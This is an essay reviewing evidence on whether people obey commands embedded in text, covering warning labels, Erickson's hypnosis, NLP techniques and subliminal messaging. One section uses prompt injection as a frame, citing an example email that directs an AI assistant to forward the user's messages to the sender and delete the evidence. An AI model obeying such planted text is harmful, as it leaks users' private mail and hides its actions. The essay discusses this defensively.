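# Do human readers obey commands embedded in the text they read?

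## What it takes for a written command to be obeyed

An embedded command is an instruction that appears inside a text whose main purpose is something else. Examples include a precaution on a tin of wood sealant, "call this number now" halfway down a scam email, and an order that one character gives another in a novel. People read such instructions every day and usually don't act on them. Hypnotists and advertisers have claimed that some embedded commands influence readers anyway, and psychologists have tested parts of that claim. Computer security researchers are now interested in the question too, because language models also process text written by other people.

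A client might ask a translator to put a French letter into English. If the last line means "Burn this after reading", she translates it and leaves the letter on her desk, without having to resist any urge to burn it. She has probably read the command more carefully than the letter's real recipient did, since she had to decide whether the French verb was closer to "burn" or to "destroy".

### From text to action

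The translator would have had to complete seven steps for the letter to end up in the fireplace. A reader can stop at any of them, and the best-known claims about embedded commands concern different steps.

| Step | How the translator could stop there | Where the step comes under test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing the words | She skips the last line | Slogans flashed in cinemas, lyrics played backwards, attention checks in surveys |
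| Understanding them | She does not know the verb | The theory that understanding a statement includes believing it |
| Recognising a command | She takes the line for the title of a film | Commands that hypnotists tuck inside ordinary sentences |
| Taking oneself as the addressee | She sees that the writer meant someone else | Hoaxes that address whoever happens to read them |
| Granting the sender authority | She thinks the writer has no say over her client's letter | Scam pages that pose as a trusted company |
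| Forming an intention | She weighs it up and decides to keep the letter | Requests to jump the queue at a copying machine |
| Acting | She means to burn it and forgets | Laboratory work on whether reading an instruction starts the response |

The order of the steps is for convenience and isn't meant as a theory of the mind. Some of the claims are that a reader can skip a step, for instance that the hand begins to move before the reader has decided anything.

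The translator in the story doesn't obey the command because she isn't its addressee. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) calls this a mediated setting, where somebody stands between the person whose intentions the words express and the person meant to receive them. For example, Clark dictates a letter to his secretary, Annie, for a friend called Ed. When he says "I'll see you Saturday", he expects to see Ed, and Annie types the sentence without taking it as a plan of her own. Clark divides listening into attending to the sounds, identifying the words and responding to what the speaker meant. In conversation one person does all three, but some jobs separate them, and a court stenographer mostly identifies words. Clark also distinguishes the addressee from overhearers, who have no rights or responsibilities in the exchange. He supports these distinctions with everyday examples, and did not measure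 whether someone in Annie's position feels any pull to act on the words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the same point with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows and writes down whatever he buys. At the checkout the two lists match, but the husband's list guides what goes into the cart, while the detective's has to fit what is already there. The translator's "Burn this after reading" is like the detective's list, because it is correct if it matches the French, whether or not anyone burns the paper.

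Grammar alone doesn't settle whether a sentence is a command. According to the encyclopedia, someone who overhears the words "shut the door" may have heard only the end of "I intend to shut the door". "You'll be more punctual in the future" contains no imperative, but it can be a prediction, an order or a threat. On the account the encyclopedia reports, a command also differs from a mere request in being made from a position of authority. Strictly, on that account, a stranger who writes "burn this" has not given a command. The term "embedded command" uses the looser everyday sense, in which any instruction counts, whoever wrote it.

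Even a perfectly good command takes effect only if the reader accepts it and acts on it. A writer can urge someone to do something just by writing "I urge you to do it", but she can't persuade them just by writing "I persuade you to do it". In one approach in linguistics, an imperative adds an item to the addressee's "to do list" only once the addressee accepts it. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, studied recordings of British conversation and distinguished four states a listener can be in: she didn't notice that anyone spoke, she noticed but didn't catch the words, she heard the words correctly, or she understood what the speaker meant. Even a listener in the last state need not comply. If someone asks for the horseradish, passing it and refusing to pass it are both proper replies. A passage of Clark's book, quoted in the blog post *Informationalized conversation*,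 says more bluntly that a listener who has understood a question can refuse to take it up.

### Where readers drop out

The points so far come from analysis of how language works. Research on product warnings is a good source of measurements. A warning label is an honest embedded command: it comes from a legitimate source, it is addressed to the product's user, and obeying it is in that user's interest. If simply reading an embedded command strongly inclined people to obey it, the effect should appear in how they respond to warnings.

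*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model with steps much like those above, running from the source and channel of a message through attention, comprehension, attitudes and motivation to behaviour. In one experiment it reviews, a warning that contained the participant's own name got more compliance than one that named nobody, as one would expect if readers ask themselves whether a message is for them. Other studies found that the source named on a warning changed how believable and how serious people rated it, though a person can rate a warning highly and still ignore it.

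A master's thesis, *The influence of position, highlighting, and imbedding on warning effectiveness*, measured separately how many people noticed, read and followed a warning on a consumer product. An observer recorded what participants did as they used the product, and afterwards they answered questions about each step. Under every label design, fewer people read the warning than noticed it, and fewer still followed it. Neither the warning's position on the label nor highlighting affected compliance, but the order of sentences within the warning section did. When a superfluous sentence came before the critical instruction, people stopped reading before they reached the instruction. Even with the best design, only 37 percent complied.

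The engineer J. Paul Frantz got larger effects by changing where the instruction appeared. Pobojewski's *Product warning labels* reports that Frantz told 80 undergraduates he was studying the effect of background music on household chores, then filmed them with a hidden camera as they unclogged a sink and sealed a plant stand. They read what they needed for the task and ignored the rest. When Frantz moved safety information from its separate box into the directions for use, the share who read it rose from 48 to 82 percent, a large increase but not the doubling the article claims. Concrete wording also helped, with "open a window" getting more than twice the compliance of "use in a well-ventilated area". Explicit precautions within the directions produced six times the compliance of the label on the product as sold. The article doesn't give the compliance rate for that original label, so even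 the improved rate could be below half.

The two experiments conflict a little. In the thesis, more people forgot to follow the critical instruction when it was placed in the directions, even though they had read it and could recall it in full afterwards. A separate warning section sharply reduced that kind of lapse. Wogalter and colleagues call the research on placement equivocal, which seems fair. The forgetting is interesting for embedded commands in general, since these readers had taken in the command and still didn't act on it.

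The effect of a written instruction may not always shrink at each step from attention to judgement to behaviour. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017) pooled 243 results from 66 articles and expressed each as a correlation, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 would be a perfect relation. For labels that urge people to cut down or stop, the effect fell from 0.32 on attention to 0.22 on judgement and 0.18 on behaviour. For labels about safe use, it fell from 0.35 on attention to 0.21 on judgement, but rose to 0.39 on behaviour. Perhaps people open a window because the label mentions it, without changing their minds about the fumes. Or the studies that measured behaviour may have differed in other ways from those that measured judgement. Either way, readers seem more likely to follow an instruction that is easy and fits what they are already doing than one that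 asks them to give something up.

Many people fail to follow genuine instructions that are meant for them and would benefit them. So when a reader ignores a malicious instruction, that alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because the reader may not have read that far.

### What would count as evidence

Compliance means doing what one is asked or told to do, whatever the reason. A story about someone who read an embedded command and then did what it said is not enough to show that the command caused the action.

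Showing that people obeyed a written command takes a comparison group that did not get it, because people do many things unprompted. Some of Frantz's students would presumably have opened a window without any label, because of the sealant's smell. The warning experiments seem to lack such a group. The "control" group in the thesis still had the critical instruction, printed among the directions, and all of Frantz's labels, as Pobojewski describes them, carried safety information in some form. Both experiments can show that one way of giving an instruction works better than another, but not how much more people comply than they would with no instruction.

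Showing that a command was obeyed also requires measuring what the reader does. Wogalter and colleagues regard behaviour in real surroundings as the ideal measure of a warning, but note that cost and risk often rule it out, so researchers ask people what they intend to do instead. In the translator's case, saying she might burn the letter would show only intention, while striking a match would be an action. Claims about covert commands, which the reader or listener is not supposed to notice, have often rested on weaker measures than either.

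Finally, a good study checks whether people noticed the command and who they thought it came from. Without the first check, nobody can tell whether a covert command worked or people saw an ordinary request and chose to grant it. To see why the source matters, suppose the translator burns the letter. If she thought the line was a note from her client, she was following her employer's instructions and was mistaken only about who wrote them. If she knew a stranger had written it to another stranger and still burned the letter, the command itself had some influence on her. A count of burned letters would not distinguish these cases.

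### One line for voices and orders

The translator's situation has recently become an engineering problem, because people now use language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, to work on documents that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places in a language model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In a typical example, someone asks an AI assistant to deal with incoming email, and the assistant follows an instruction in one of the emails to forward the three most interesting recent messages to the sender and then delete the evidence.

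That example comes from *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on Schneier on Security in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier compares the problem to an old fault in the telephone network. In the 1960s, a caller who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make calls without paying. The phone hacker John Draper noticed that a plastic whistle from a box of breakfast cereal produced that tone. Other people faked the tones that signalled falling coins, or the ones that repair equipment used. These tricks worked because the switch, the machine that routed calls, received its commands over the same line that carried the voices. AT&T could sometimes change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret. That might stop a particular trick, but anyone who could make a sound into the receiver could still, in principle, send the switch a command.

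Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by sending control commands over a different channel from the voice line, so whistling into the phone could no longer control the switch. This is channel separation, which means carrying commands by a route that the material being processed cannot write to. It works even if the switch gets no better at telling a genuine tone from a fake one.

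The old switch in effect performed only two of the seven steps, detecting a tone and acting on it. The translator performs all seven, but she has little or no separate channel for instructions. Her client's request and the letter both reach her as language, and they would share a sheet if the client wrote "English by Friday, please" across the top of the page. She is a single-stream reader, a human or machine that receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same input. The label fits people imperfectly, because she also remembers taking the job, knows who handed her the page and can tell two people's handwriting apart. If she resists commands embedded in the letter, these clues may be a large part of the reason.

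A single-stream reader is robust if she carries out the instructions of people entitled to give them and no others. Ignoring every instruction is not enough, because a translator who did that would be useless to her client, even though the letter could not misdirect her. Whether anyone can build a language model that meets this standard is in dispute, and the obvious precedent to check is whether people meet it. Readers of Schneier's essay brought up human behavior within hours. One, who signed as Jay, expected that a human assistant who received the thieving email would at worst ask the boss to confirm it. Replying to another commenter on Schneier on Security, Schneier granted that human and AI assistants will both make mistakes, and thought it more interesting to ask whether they make the same kinds. Jay's expectation is plausible, but it is a guess about how people behave, and psychologists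 have spent decades collecting evidence that bears on it.

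## Embedded commands in hypnosis and neuro-linguistic programming

Some teachers of persuasion claim that an embedded command works best when the reader or listener doesn't notice it. The idea comes mainly from the American psychiatrist Milton Erickson, who published an account of his "interspersal technique" in 1966. He would talk to a patient at length about something harmless and scatter therapeutic suggestions throughout, saying them with a slightly different intonation. Bandler and Grinder reprinted the account in full in *Patterns Of The Hypnotic Techniques Of Milton Erickson* (1975).

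One of the patients, a florist Erickson calls Joe, was in severe pain from a cancer that had started on his face, and was expected to live about a month. Joe disliked even the word "hypnosis", so Erickson talked to him about how a tomato seed soaks up the rain, how good the plant must feel, and how comfortable it is to watch something grow. Partway through, Joe's wife tiptoed in with a note asking when the hypnosis was going to start. By Erickson's account, Joe was already in a trance and didn't see her. Joe later went home, where he put on weight and could control his occasional pain with aspirin or a small dose of a narcotic. He died about three months after the first visit.

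It is hard to tell from this story how much the marked words helped Joe. Erickson thought Joe was suffering toxic effects from too much medication and had asked the hospital to stop it early that morning, so Joe may have improved partly because he was recovering from the drugs. Joe was also getting hours of attention from a visitor who shared his love of plants. Erickson himself gave much of the credit to what the patient wanted. He thought Joe had no real interest in the tomato plant but badly wanted comfort and sleep, and so strongly needed to find something in the talk that he could use. A retired farmer who got the same treatment for a bladder problem also wanted help. He had told Erickson the whole history of the problem and then demanded that Erickson hypnotise and cure him.

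### The headache dictation

Erickson also reports something closer to an experiment. In the early 1930s, at Worcester State Hospital in Massachusetts, he worked with a secretary who had regular migraines lasting three hours or more and who strongly objected to hypnosis. While she had a headache, he dictated transcripts of psychotic patients' incoherent speech to her, into which he had inserted suggestions meant for her. Each time, the headache went away within about 15 minutes. Neither routine dictation nor incoherent speech without the suggestions relieved her headaches.

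The secretary was so pleased that she kept a copy of one transcript and asked other people to dictate it to her. None of their readings worked. Erickson said this was because the reader had to speak with some awareness of what the words were meant to express.

The experiment involved only one woman, and Erickson knew which text he was reading, so he may have behaved differently when he read the doctored ones. Nobody else at the hospital knew an experiment was going on. If his report is accurate, the suggestions failed without his voice, even though the transcript contained all of them and the secretary wanted them to work. That is evidence against the idea that hidden commands would work in an email.

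### How the command is supposed to work

Richard Bandler and John Grinder turned Erickson's practice into a general theory of influence. In the 1970s they watched Erickson and other well-known therapists at work and used what they saw to build neuro-linguistic programming (NLP), a system of therapy and self-improvement that trainers now sell to companies, schools and the public.

One of their examples is a sentence in which Erickson mentions a man he once knew who really understood how to feel good about something. The words "feel good" would be a command if they stood alone, as would "shut the door" in "I intend to shut the door". If Erickson changes his tone for those two words, he is using what Bandler and Grinder call analogical marking, which means dividing a sentence into separate messages by something other than the words. They say clients rarely notice the change of tone, and that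 those who do are very unlikely to connect it with the words. The tomato plant example also relies on the fact that plants don't feel anything. A listener who hears that the plant can feel good has to look for another meaning, most likely that he can feel good himself.

Put together, the claimed mechanism has five stages:

1. The speaker or writer puts a short command inside a sentence about something else.
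2. A change of voice or typeface sets the words of the command apart.
3. The conscious mind follows the sentence and misses the command.
4. The unconscious mind collects the marked words and takes them as an instruction.
5. The person acts on it, having had no chance to object.

Anyone can observe the first two stages. The other three are guesses about what happens in the listener. Bandler and Grinder support them with Erickson's cases and a line-by-line commentary on his wording. They concede that they cannot fully say what an unconscious mind is, but they suspect it includes language processing below awareness and some functions of the brain's non-dominant hemisphere.

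The original claim was also fairly modest about what the listener would do, since most patients would like to "feel good" anyway. Later practitioners applied the same mechanism to whatever the speaker wants.

### Sending a friend to the store

Holland, an NLP coach, repeats an example from the trainer Steve G. Jones in a blog post that offers to teach readers how to influence "just about anyone to do anything". In the example, you want a friend to go and buy you some food, so you shorten the request to "go to store" and hide those three words in an anecdote. You say that you were looking for somebody's house and weren't sure which way to GO, so you asked TWO people, who told you to drive up to the next STORE and turn left. You stress the words in capitals very slightly. According to Holland, the friend won't realise that you have given a command but will eventually comply.

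For this to work, the friend has to pick up an emphasis too faint to notice, join three separated words, and hear "two" as "to". Then she has to take the result as an instruction to herself, now, although the story is about someone else on another day. The anecdote also contains two complete, openly stated instructions, to drive to the next store and to turn left, and nobody expects her to follow the second one. Even if she does go to the store, she won't know what to buy, because the three words don't include the food.

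Holland adds that the technique works just as well in emails and text messages if the writer puts the words in capitals, a different font or a larger size. Writing makes two of the difficulties worse. The explanation for "two" is that the brain can't tell apart words that sound alike, but these words are spelled differently on the page. Bandler and Grinder's theory also requires a mark that the unconscious mind can use but the conscious mind overlooks, and a friend who gets a message with GO, TWO and STORE in capitals will probably notice them. In the warning-label thesis described earlier, highlighting did not even get more people to obey an instruction that was openly addressed to them.

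*Embedded Commands*, a handout from the training company Advanced Influence, says commands are easier to use in writing because the writer can set them in bold, italics or another colour. It recommends phrases of two to four words, such as "buy now" and "follow my lead". One of its examples is an old slogan, "Have a Pepsi Day", which contains the command "Have a Pepsi". Even if the slogan sold a lot of Pepsi, the reason might have been that it repeated the drink's name, not that it contained a command. Testing this would require a comparison with a slogan that names Pepsi just as often but contains no command.

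The handout also contains the sentence "Studies show that embedded commands can actually change our attitudes or beliefs", without naming any studies. Nearly the same sentence appears in training material by Mortensen (2009), also without a study. The writers may have been thinking of research on subliminal messages, but the words in those messages are too faint or too brief to perceive consciously, whereas anyone can read words in bold.

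### What researchers have tested

Researchers can test the idea that hidden suggestions get round people's objections by comparing indirect suggestions with direct ones. In 1980 Erickson and his collaborator Ernest Rossi wrote that indirect suggestion tends to bypass conscious criticism and so can be more effective than direct suggestion. Telling Joe that he is becoming comfortable would be a direct suggestion, and telling him that the tomato plant is would be an indirect one. In 1993 Lynn, Neufeld and Mare reviewed the experiments comparing the two styles and found that the best-controlled ones did not support the claim that indirect suggestion works better. The people in those experiments had agreed to receive suggestions. If hiding a suggestion gives no clear advantage even with them, a command hidden in a friend's anecdote seems unlikely to make the listener obey.

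A 1986 experiment by Dixon and colleagues comes closer to ordinary persuasion. They divided 98 undergraduates into three groups. One heard a message based on Bandler and Grinder's NLP advice, with metaphors, devices based on the sounds of words, and statements that match the listener's own experience. Another heard a direct message, and the third heard only information. The groups' attitudes did not differ afterwards, but the direct message did better than the other two on the measure of behaviour. Because the experiment tested several techniques together, it can't show what a marked command would do by itself.

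Most research on NLP has been about things other than embedded commands. *A Review of Research Findings on Neuro-Linguistic Programming* (Witkowski, 2012) narrowed 401 publications to 21 studies that had acceptable methods and tested either NLP's basic claims or its techniques. Eight tested whether the direction of a person's gaze reveals if they are thinking in pictures, sounds or feelings, and seven found that it doesn't. Three tested whether it helps to match the other person's preferred way of thinking or speaking, with one clearly favourable result, one weak one and one failure. The other ten tested NLP techniques on problems ranging from fear of public speaking to asthma, and seven found no support for them. The asthma patients did improve, but there were only 30 of them, and the treated group got NLP on top of normal medical care, so any extra treatment might have had the same effect.

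Witkowski concludes that NLP is ineffective both as a model of the mind and as a set of techniques for influence and persuasion. That seems right about the eye movements and fair about the therapies. But it goes beyond the evidence on embedded commands, because only one of the 21 studies, the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, comes close to testing them. A committee of the US National Research council, which advised the Army on such techniques, was more careful. Witkowski quotes its finding that there was little if any evidence that NLP is effective "as a strategy for social influence".

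Passmore and Rowson (2019), in *Neuro-linguistic-programming*, looked for evidence on NLP in coaching and found 40 peer-reviewed papers. More than half were conceptual papers, literature reviews or book reviews, and they counted only two quantitative studies. They report finding no randomised controlled trial, although their table lists one, with 180 stroke patients. That trial combined NLP with health education, and the early difference in depression between the groups had disappeared by follow-up. Passmore and Rowson advise coaches to ignore the NLP brand. They looked closely at eye movements and matching but did not examine embedded commands.

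Researchers have repeatedly tested the claims about eye movements and matching, with mostly negative results, but have barely tested embedded commands. No controlled trial of marked commands in writing appears to have been published. This is odd, because such a trial would be cheap. A researcher could send half of a large group an email with the three words in capitals, send the other half the same email with three unrelated words in capitals, and count how many people in each group did what the command said. A third group could get a plain request. The researcher would also need to ask people afterwards whether they had noticed the command, since anyone who spotted it and followed it for fun would not have been influenced covertly. Companies that sell by email routinely compare versions of their messages, and if capitals could do what Holland describes, somebody would probably have published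 the numbers by now. The lack of published results is a reason to doubt the claim, though a weaker one than a failed trial would be.

Recent studies of "hypnotic" advertising do not show whether readers obey embedded commands. Mohammed and Khalaf (2025), in *Stylistic Analysis of Hypnotic Language in Selected KFC-Written Advertisements*, set out to discover which of Erickson's patterns KFC uses and how these change customers' perceptions. They sort the wording of the advertisements into his categories, which can answer the first question but not the second, because the wording doesn't show how customers respond to it. Their abstract opens by calling hypnotic language a very successful way to influence customers, so they assume the effect they mean to explore. They do cite earlier research in which people rated advertisements with a lot of hypnotic language as more persuasive than advertisements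 with little. This is some evidence that people find the style appealing. But rating an advertisement is a conscious judgement, which an embedded command is meant to avoid, and the rating doesn't show whether the person bought the product.

### "You have to do it properly"

Practitioners dispute the negative studies. In 1985 Einspruch and Forman reviewed 39 experiments on NLP and argued that the researchers had made methodological errors and did not know enough about the theory. On this view, a fair test would study trained practitioners with real clients, because influence depends on rapport, long practice and fitting the words to the individual, and a student reading a script in a laboratory has none of these.

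This reply has some merit. An untrained person can use a technique badly and get no result, and in one of the matching studies, 20 participants rated an interviewer as more empathic when the interviewer's language matched theirs. But the predictions that follow from the reply have not held up well when researchers have checked them. One experiment in Witkowski's review tested hypnotic inductions (the opening routines of a hypnosis session) tailored to the preferred senses of 60 undergraduates, and found that the tailoring did not make hypnosis any deeper.

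*Myths and Misconceptions About Hypnosis and Suggestion* (Lynn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2020) looks at the hypnotist's skill more generally. In a 1976 study, inexperienced experimenters got about the same responses as the published norms for the standard test, although 79 percent of participants in one survey agreed that success depends on the hypnotist's skill. According to Lynn and colleagues, a hypnotist who can build rapport or comes across as an authority may do somewhat better, but neither ability takes extensive training. They also report that no type of induction is reliably better than the others, but warn that the research on this is thin and its results vary a lot. This evidence concerns open suggestions in hypnosis, so it weakens the general appeal to skill but doesn't directly test what a master of embedded commands could do.

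In any case, the reply doesn't support the written version of the technique. An email has no tone of voice and can't adjust to the reader's breathing, as Erickson did with his patients. If the technique needs a gifted practitioner in the room, Holland is wrong to promise that anyone can use it by changing a font. The secretary's headache, which went away only when Erickson did the reading, is the best evidence both that skill matters and that the text alone does nothing.

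### What hypnosis can do

Hypnosis can nevertheless have real clinical benefits. Orne (1976) points out in *Mechanisms of Hypnotic Pain Control* that surgeons have performed operations, from appendectomies to open heart surgery, with hypnosis as the only anaesthetic. Lynn and colleagues describe good results for chronic pain, irritable bowel syndrome and nausea during chemotherapy, among other problems. In one pooled analysis they summarise, the average client who had hypnosis with cognitive-behavioural therapy improved more than at least 70 percent of clients who had the same therapy without hypnosis.

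The hypnotists in these cases were giving suggestions, not commands. Instead of telling someone to raise her arm, a hypnotist might tell her that it is getting light and will float up by itself, and if the suggestion works, that is how it feels to her. People who respond aren't just being polite. In some experiments, participants who thought they were alone kept responding to taped suggestions while a hidden camera filmed them.

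Hypnosis adds little to people's ability to respond to suggestions. They respond to most of the same suggestions without induction, and when researchers find a difference, it is typically at most about two extra suggestions out of twelve. People therefore don't need to be in a trance to respond, which might encourage supporters of embedded commands. However, the people in these studies knew they were receiving suggestions and had chosen to go along with them. They could also stop. When experimenters told participants that they could become deeply absorbed in the suggestions and still resist them, the participants did not respond to 95 percent of them.

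The psychiatrist Martin Orne thought the setting explained most of hypnotists' apparent power. In *On the construct of hypnosis*, Orne (1980) writes that if he began telling an acquaintance over lunch that the acquaintance's eyes were growing heavy, the acquaintance would wonder what was wrong and might ask whether Orne was feeling all right. Orne had seen people hypnotised in only three kinds of setting: treatment, an experiment, and a lecture demonstration or entertainment. In each, people have agreed to take part and expect to do odd things when asked.

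People also do odd things without hypnosis. Orne liked to begin a lecture by asking one student for his left shoe, another for his watch and another for his wallet, and he reports that they always handed them over. If he had hypnotised them first, the audience would have taken their obedience as proof that he controlled them. That conclusion would again lack a comparison group, as does the one about Joe and the tomato plant. After reviewing the research, Orne saw no evidence that hypnosis gives the hypnotist any more control over what a person does.

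Orne also proposes a test that readers can try on twenty casual acquaintances. The reader asks ten of them for a favour and, when they agree, tells them to do ten push-ups. They will generally laugh and ask if something is wrong with the reader. The reader asks the other ten for a favour, asks whether they will take part in an experiment, writes down the name, date and time, and then tells them to do ten push-ups. They will typically ask, "Where?" Orne gives no figures, so this is more of an illustration than a study. But the request is open and identical in both cases, and the answer changes because people think they know why someone is asking. The writer of an embedded command hides the request and so can't give a reason for it. If Orne is right about the push-ups, Holland's friend is much more likely to go to the store if you tell her that you are hungry.

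## Messages hidden from awareness: cinema slogans, reversed lyrics and a card trick

Holland's friend could have seen the capital letters. Other people have tried to hide the words themselves, using subliminal messages that are too brief to read or too quiet to hear. If such a command worked, a reader would obey it without taking even the first of the seven steps, noticing the words.

### Popcorn in Fort Lee

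The idea became famous on 12 September 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference in New York. He said he had installed a special projector in a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, and that for six weeks it had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen during the film, for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds. According to his figures, which Messaris (2013) repeats in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, the cinema had 45,699 customers in that time, and sales rose by 18.1 percent for Coca-Cola and 57.5 percent for popcorn.

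Newspapers and politicians were outraged, and Britain and Australia banned subliminal advertising. But Vicary had claimed less than his critics feared. According to Cecil Adams in *Does subliminal advertising work?*, Vicary said the flashes could only serve as a reminder and couldn't persuade people to do anything they didn't already want to do.

Vicary never published his data, although the Advertising Research Foundation pressed him for it in 1958. Pratkanis (1992) points out in *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* that one of the most detailed accounts of the experiment appeared in a magazine for junior high school students. Even if the sales figures were real, they wouldn't prove much. Saegert notes in *Advertising, Subliminal* that the original news report mentions no audience who saw the film without the flashes, and no earlier sales figures from days with similar weather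 and crowds. The test supposedly ran in summer, so hot weather could have explained the extra Coke sales. The trade magazine B&T reports that the cinema's own manager told *Motion Picture Daily* that the experiment had made no difference.

Sceptics asked Vicary for a demonstration. He sometimes had trouble getting the machine to work, and when it did, the audience felt little urge to obey. One member of the Federal Communications Commission said, "I refuse to get excited about it—I don't think it works". The president of a research company then challenged Vicary to an independently supervised, controlled test, and sales of Coke and popcorn didn't change.

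In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Phone now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme. Nobody phoned the station, and overall telephone use did not rise. The broadcaster then invited viewers to guess the message. Close to 500 people wrote in and none guessed correctly, but almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty during the show, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn. If the message had been "Eat now", those letters would have looked like proof that it worked.

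In a 1962 interview with *Advertising Age*, Vicary called his invention a gimmick. Pratkanis and many other writers describe this as a confession that he made the study up, but the words Pratkanis quotes are a little weaker. Vicary said he had done no research beyond what he needed to file for a patent, and that he had "a small amount of data-too small to be meaningful". So he may have tried something out in Fort Lee, but six weeks of sales to 45,699 people would not be a small amount of data.

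Other attempts at hidden commands did no better. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* describes how a television station in Wichita, Kansas, got police permission in 1978 to flash "Now call the chief" during a report on a serial killer, in the hope that he was watching. He stayed free until 2005, but this is a single case, and he may not have seen the report. A television station in Indianapolis ran a more informative test. It showed subliminal advertisements for a food product for a week, and sales rose by 1 percent, which could easily be chance. In another week it showed ordinary advertisements designed to attract as much attention as possible, and sales rose by 282 percent.

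### Why a flash can be too short

People can be unaware of a message in a weaker or a stronger sense, which Vokey's chapter *Subliminal Messages* distinguishes with two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they are only guessing, but their guesses can still be better than chance until the message also falls below the lower, objective threshold. In an 1898 experiment, people looked at cards from so far away that each letter or number was a blur. They were sure they were guessing, yet they named the characters correctly more often than expected by chance. The cards were below their subjective threshold but above the objective one.

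Vokey finds no good evidence that anything below the objective threshold affects people at all, and he places Vicary's flashes well below it. If he is right, the command to eat popcorn never reached the audience in Fort Lee, so we can't say they resisted it.

By the early 1990s, self-help tapes advertised as containing hidden messages were a $50-million-a-year business. Customers heard music or ocean waves, while a voice too quiet to hear supposedly repeated sentences such as "I have high self-worth and high self-esteem". That is a statement, not a command, but the manufacturers relied on the same theory as the teachers of embedded commands. When the psychologist Philip Merikle analysed the sound on a collection of tapes, he found music but no voice.

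Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested in 1991 whether the tapes worked. They gave 237 volunteers cassettes of classical music that, according to the manufacturer, held hidden messages to improve either memory or self-esteem. Half of the cassettes had the wrong label, so some volunteers who thought they had the memory tape had the self-esteem tape, and vice versa. The volunteers listened every day for five weeks.

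The hidden messages had no effect on memory or self-esteem, but the printed labels, which everyone could read, affected what people believed. Those who thought they had a memory tape tended to report a better memory, whichever tape they had, and the same was true of self-esteem. Pratkanis, who worked on the study, calls this an illusory placebo effect, because people expected an improvement and then perceived one that didn't show up in the tests.

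Pratkanis counted nine independent studies of subliminal tapes, none of which found the promised effect. In the longest of those he describes, 270 Los Angeles police recruits listened to music for 24 weeks. For some, the music contained hidden messages about the law or marksmanship, but these improved neither their knowledge of the law nor their shooting.

The commercial tapes used in these studies may have been badly made. Egermann, Kopiez and Reuter (2006) avoided this problem in *Is there an effect of subliminal messages in music on choice behavior?* by making their own recordings. They composed two pieces of instrumental pop and mixed in a man's voice just too quietly to hear. In one piece he said "Sonne" (German for "sun") 60 times in 100 seconds, and the listeners had to mark any word they liked on a list of ten. In the other he said "Alora" 108 times in about three minutes. The listeners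 then chose between four bottles of water with invented names, one of them Alora, by dropping a chip into a box. Each group heard one piece with its hidden word and the other without, so each served as the other's control.

The 66 music students did not choose either word significantly more often when it was hidden in the music, and neither did 82 children aged 7 to 11. The children picked Alora more than any other water, but it was also the favourite among those whose music didn't contain the name, so they probably just liked the sound of the name or the look of the bottle.

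The experiment had only 32 to 46 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect. Egermann and colleagues also doubt that a hidden voice could work in principle. When two sounds of similar frequency reach the ear together, the louder one largely drowns out the quieter one, so the auditory nerve may carry little or no trace of the voice to the brain.

### Playing it backwards

Listeners can hear reversed speech, but they can't understand it. In the early 1980s several preachers in the United States and Canada warned that rock bands had recorded satanic messages backwards in their songs. They claimed that young people who played the records forwards took in the meaning without knowing it. Arkansas passed a bill requiring a warning on such records.

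When a preacher came to Lethbridge, in Canada, to smash records, a local radio announcer asked two psychologists there whether he had a point. Vokey and Read (1985), in *Subliminal Messages*, looked for research on the matter, found none, and played reversed speech to 65 students. The students were good at judging the voice and poor at judging the words:

| What the students had to judge | Correct | By guessing |
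| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the speaker was a man or a woman | 98.9 percent | 50 percent |
| Whether the language was English, French or German | 46.7 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Whether a given word had been in the sentence | 55.8 percent | 50 percent |

Vokey and Read also tested whether reversed messages influence listeners unconsciously, which is where the preachers would say the danger lies. They used such messages to try to influence how people spelled homophones, words like "feat" and "feet" that sound alike but are spelled differently, and found no effect, according to Egermann and colleagues. If reversed speech can't influence something as minor as a choice of spelling, it is hard to see how it could lead someone into a life of sin.

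Audiences at the preachers' lectures heard the messages so clearly mostly because the preacher had told them what to listen for. Vokey's example is "Jesus loves you", which played backwards sounds something like "we smell sausage", especially to someone who already expects to hear that phrase.

The question came before a court in Reno, Nevada, in 1990. In December 1985, two young men spent an afternoon drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to an album by the heavy metal band Judas Priest, then attempted suicide. One died immediately. Their families sued the band and its record company, alleging that the album contained reversed messages and that one song also contained the words "Do it", recorded forwards but hidden in the music.

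Vokey, who gave evidence for the defence, says the trial came to centre on the words "Do it". The judge ruled that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect subliminal messages, because listeners can't reject a message they are unaware of. But he found for the band because the families had not proved that anyone had put the words on the record deliberately. Brannon and Brock, in *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy*, add that the judge accepted that the words were there. They also report that one psychologist testified that the words could have contributed to the suicide. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether a hidden command can make anyone act.

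In the experiments so far, messages that people couldn't detect had no effect on what they did. The judge, however, assumed that a message keeps its influence when the listener isn't aware of it. Even if "Do it" worked as a hidden command, it wouldn't specify an action, so the listener would have to supply the "it" from whatever was already on his mind.

### Iced tea for the thirsty

Some psychologists think the sceptics went too far. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999) argued in *What every skeptic should know about subliminal persuasion* that subliminal stimuli can affect people's preferences, judgements and even behaviour.

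The early evidence for such effects in advertising was poor. In 1970 the marketing researcher Del Hawkins flashed the word "Coke" 40 times at people who thought they were in a study of car brands. Afterwards they rated themselves thirstier than a group shown a nonsense syllable. Hawkins and a colleague later failed to replicate the result, and Saegert reports that the claim was then retracted. A 1996 meta-analysis of subliminal advertising studies found a negligible effect.

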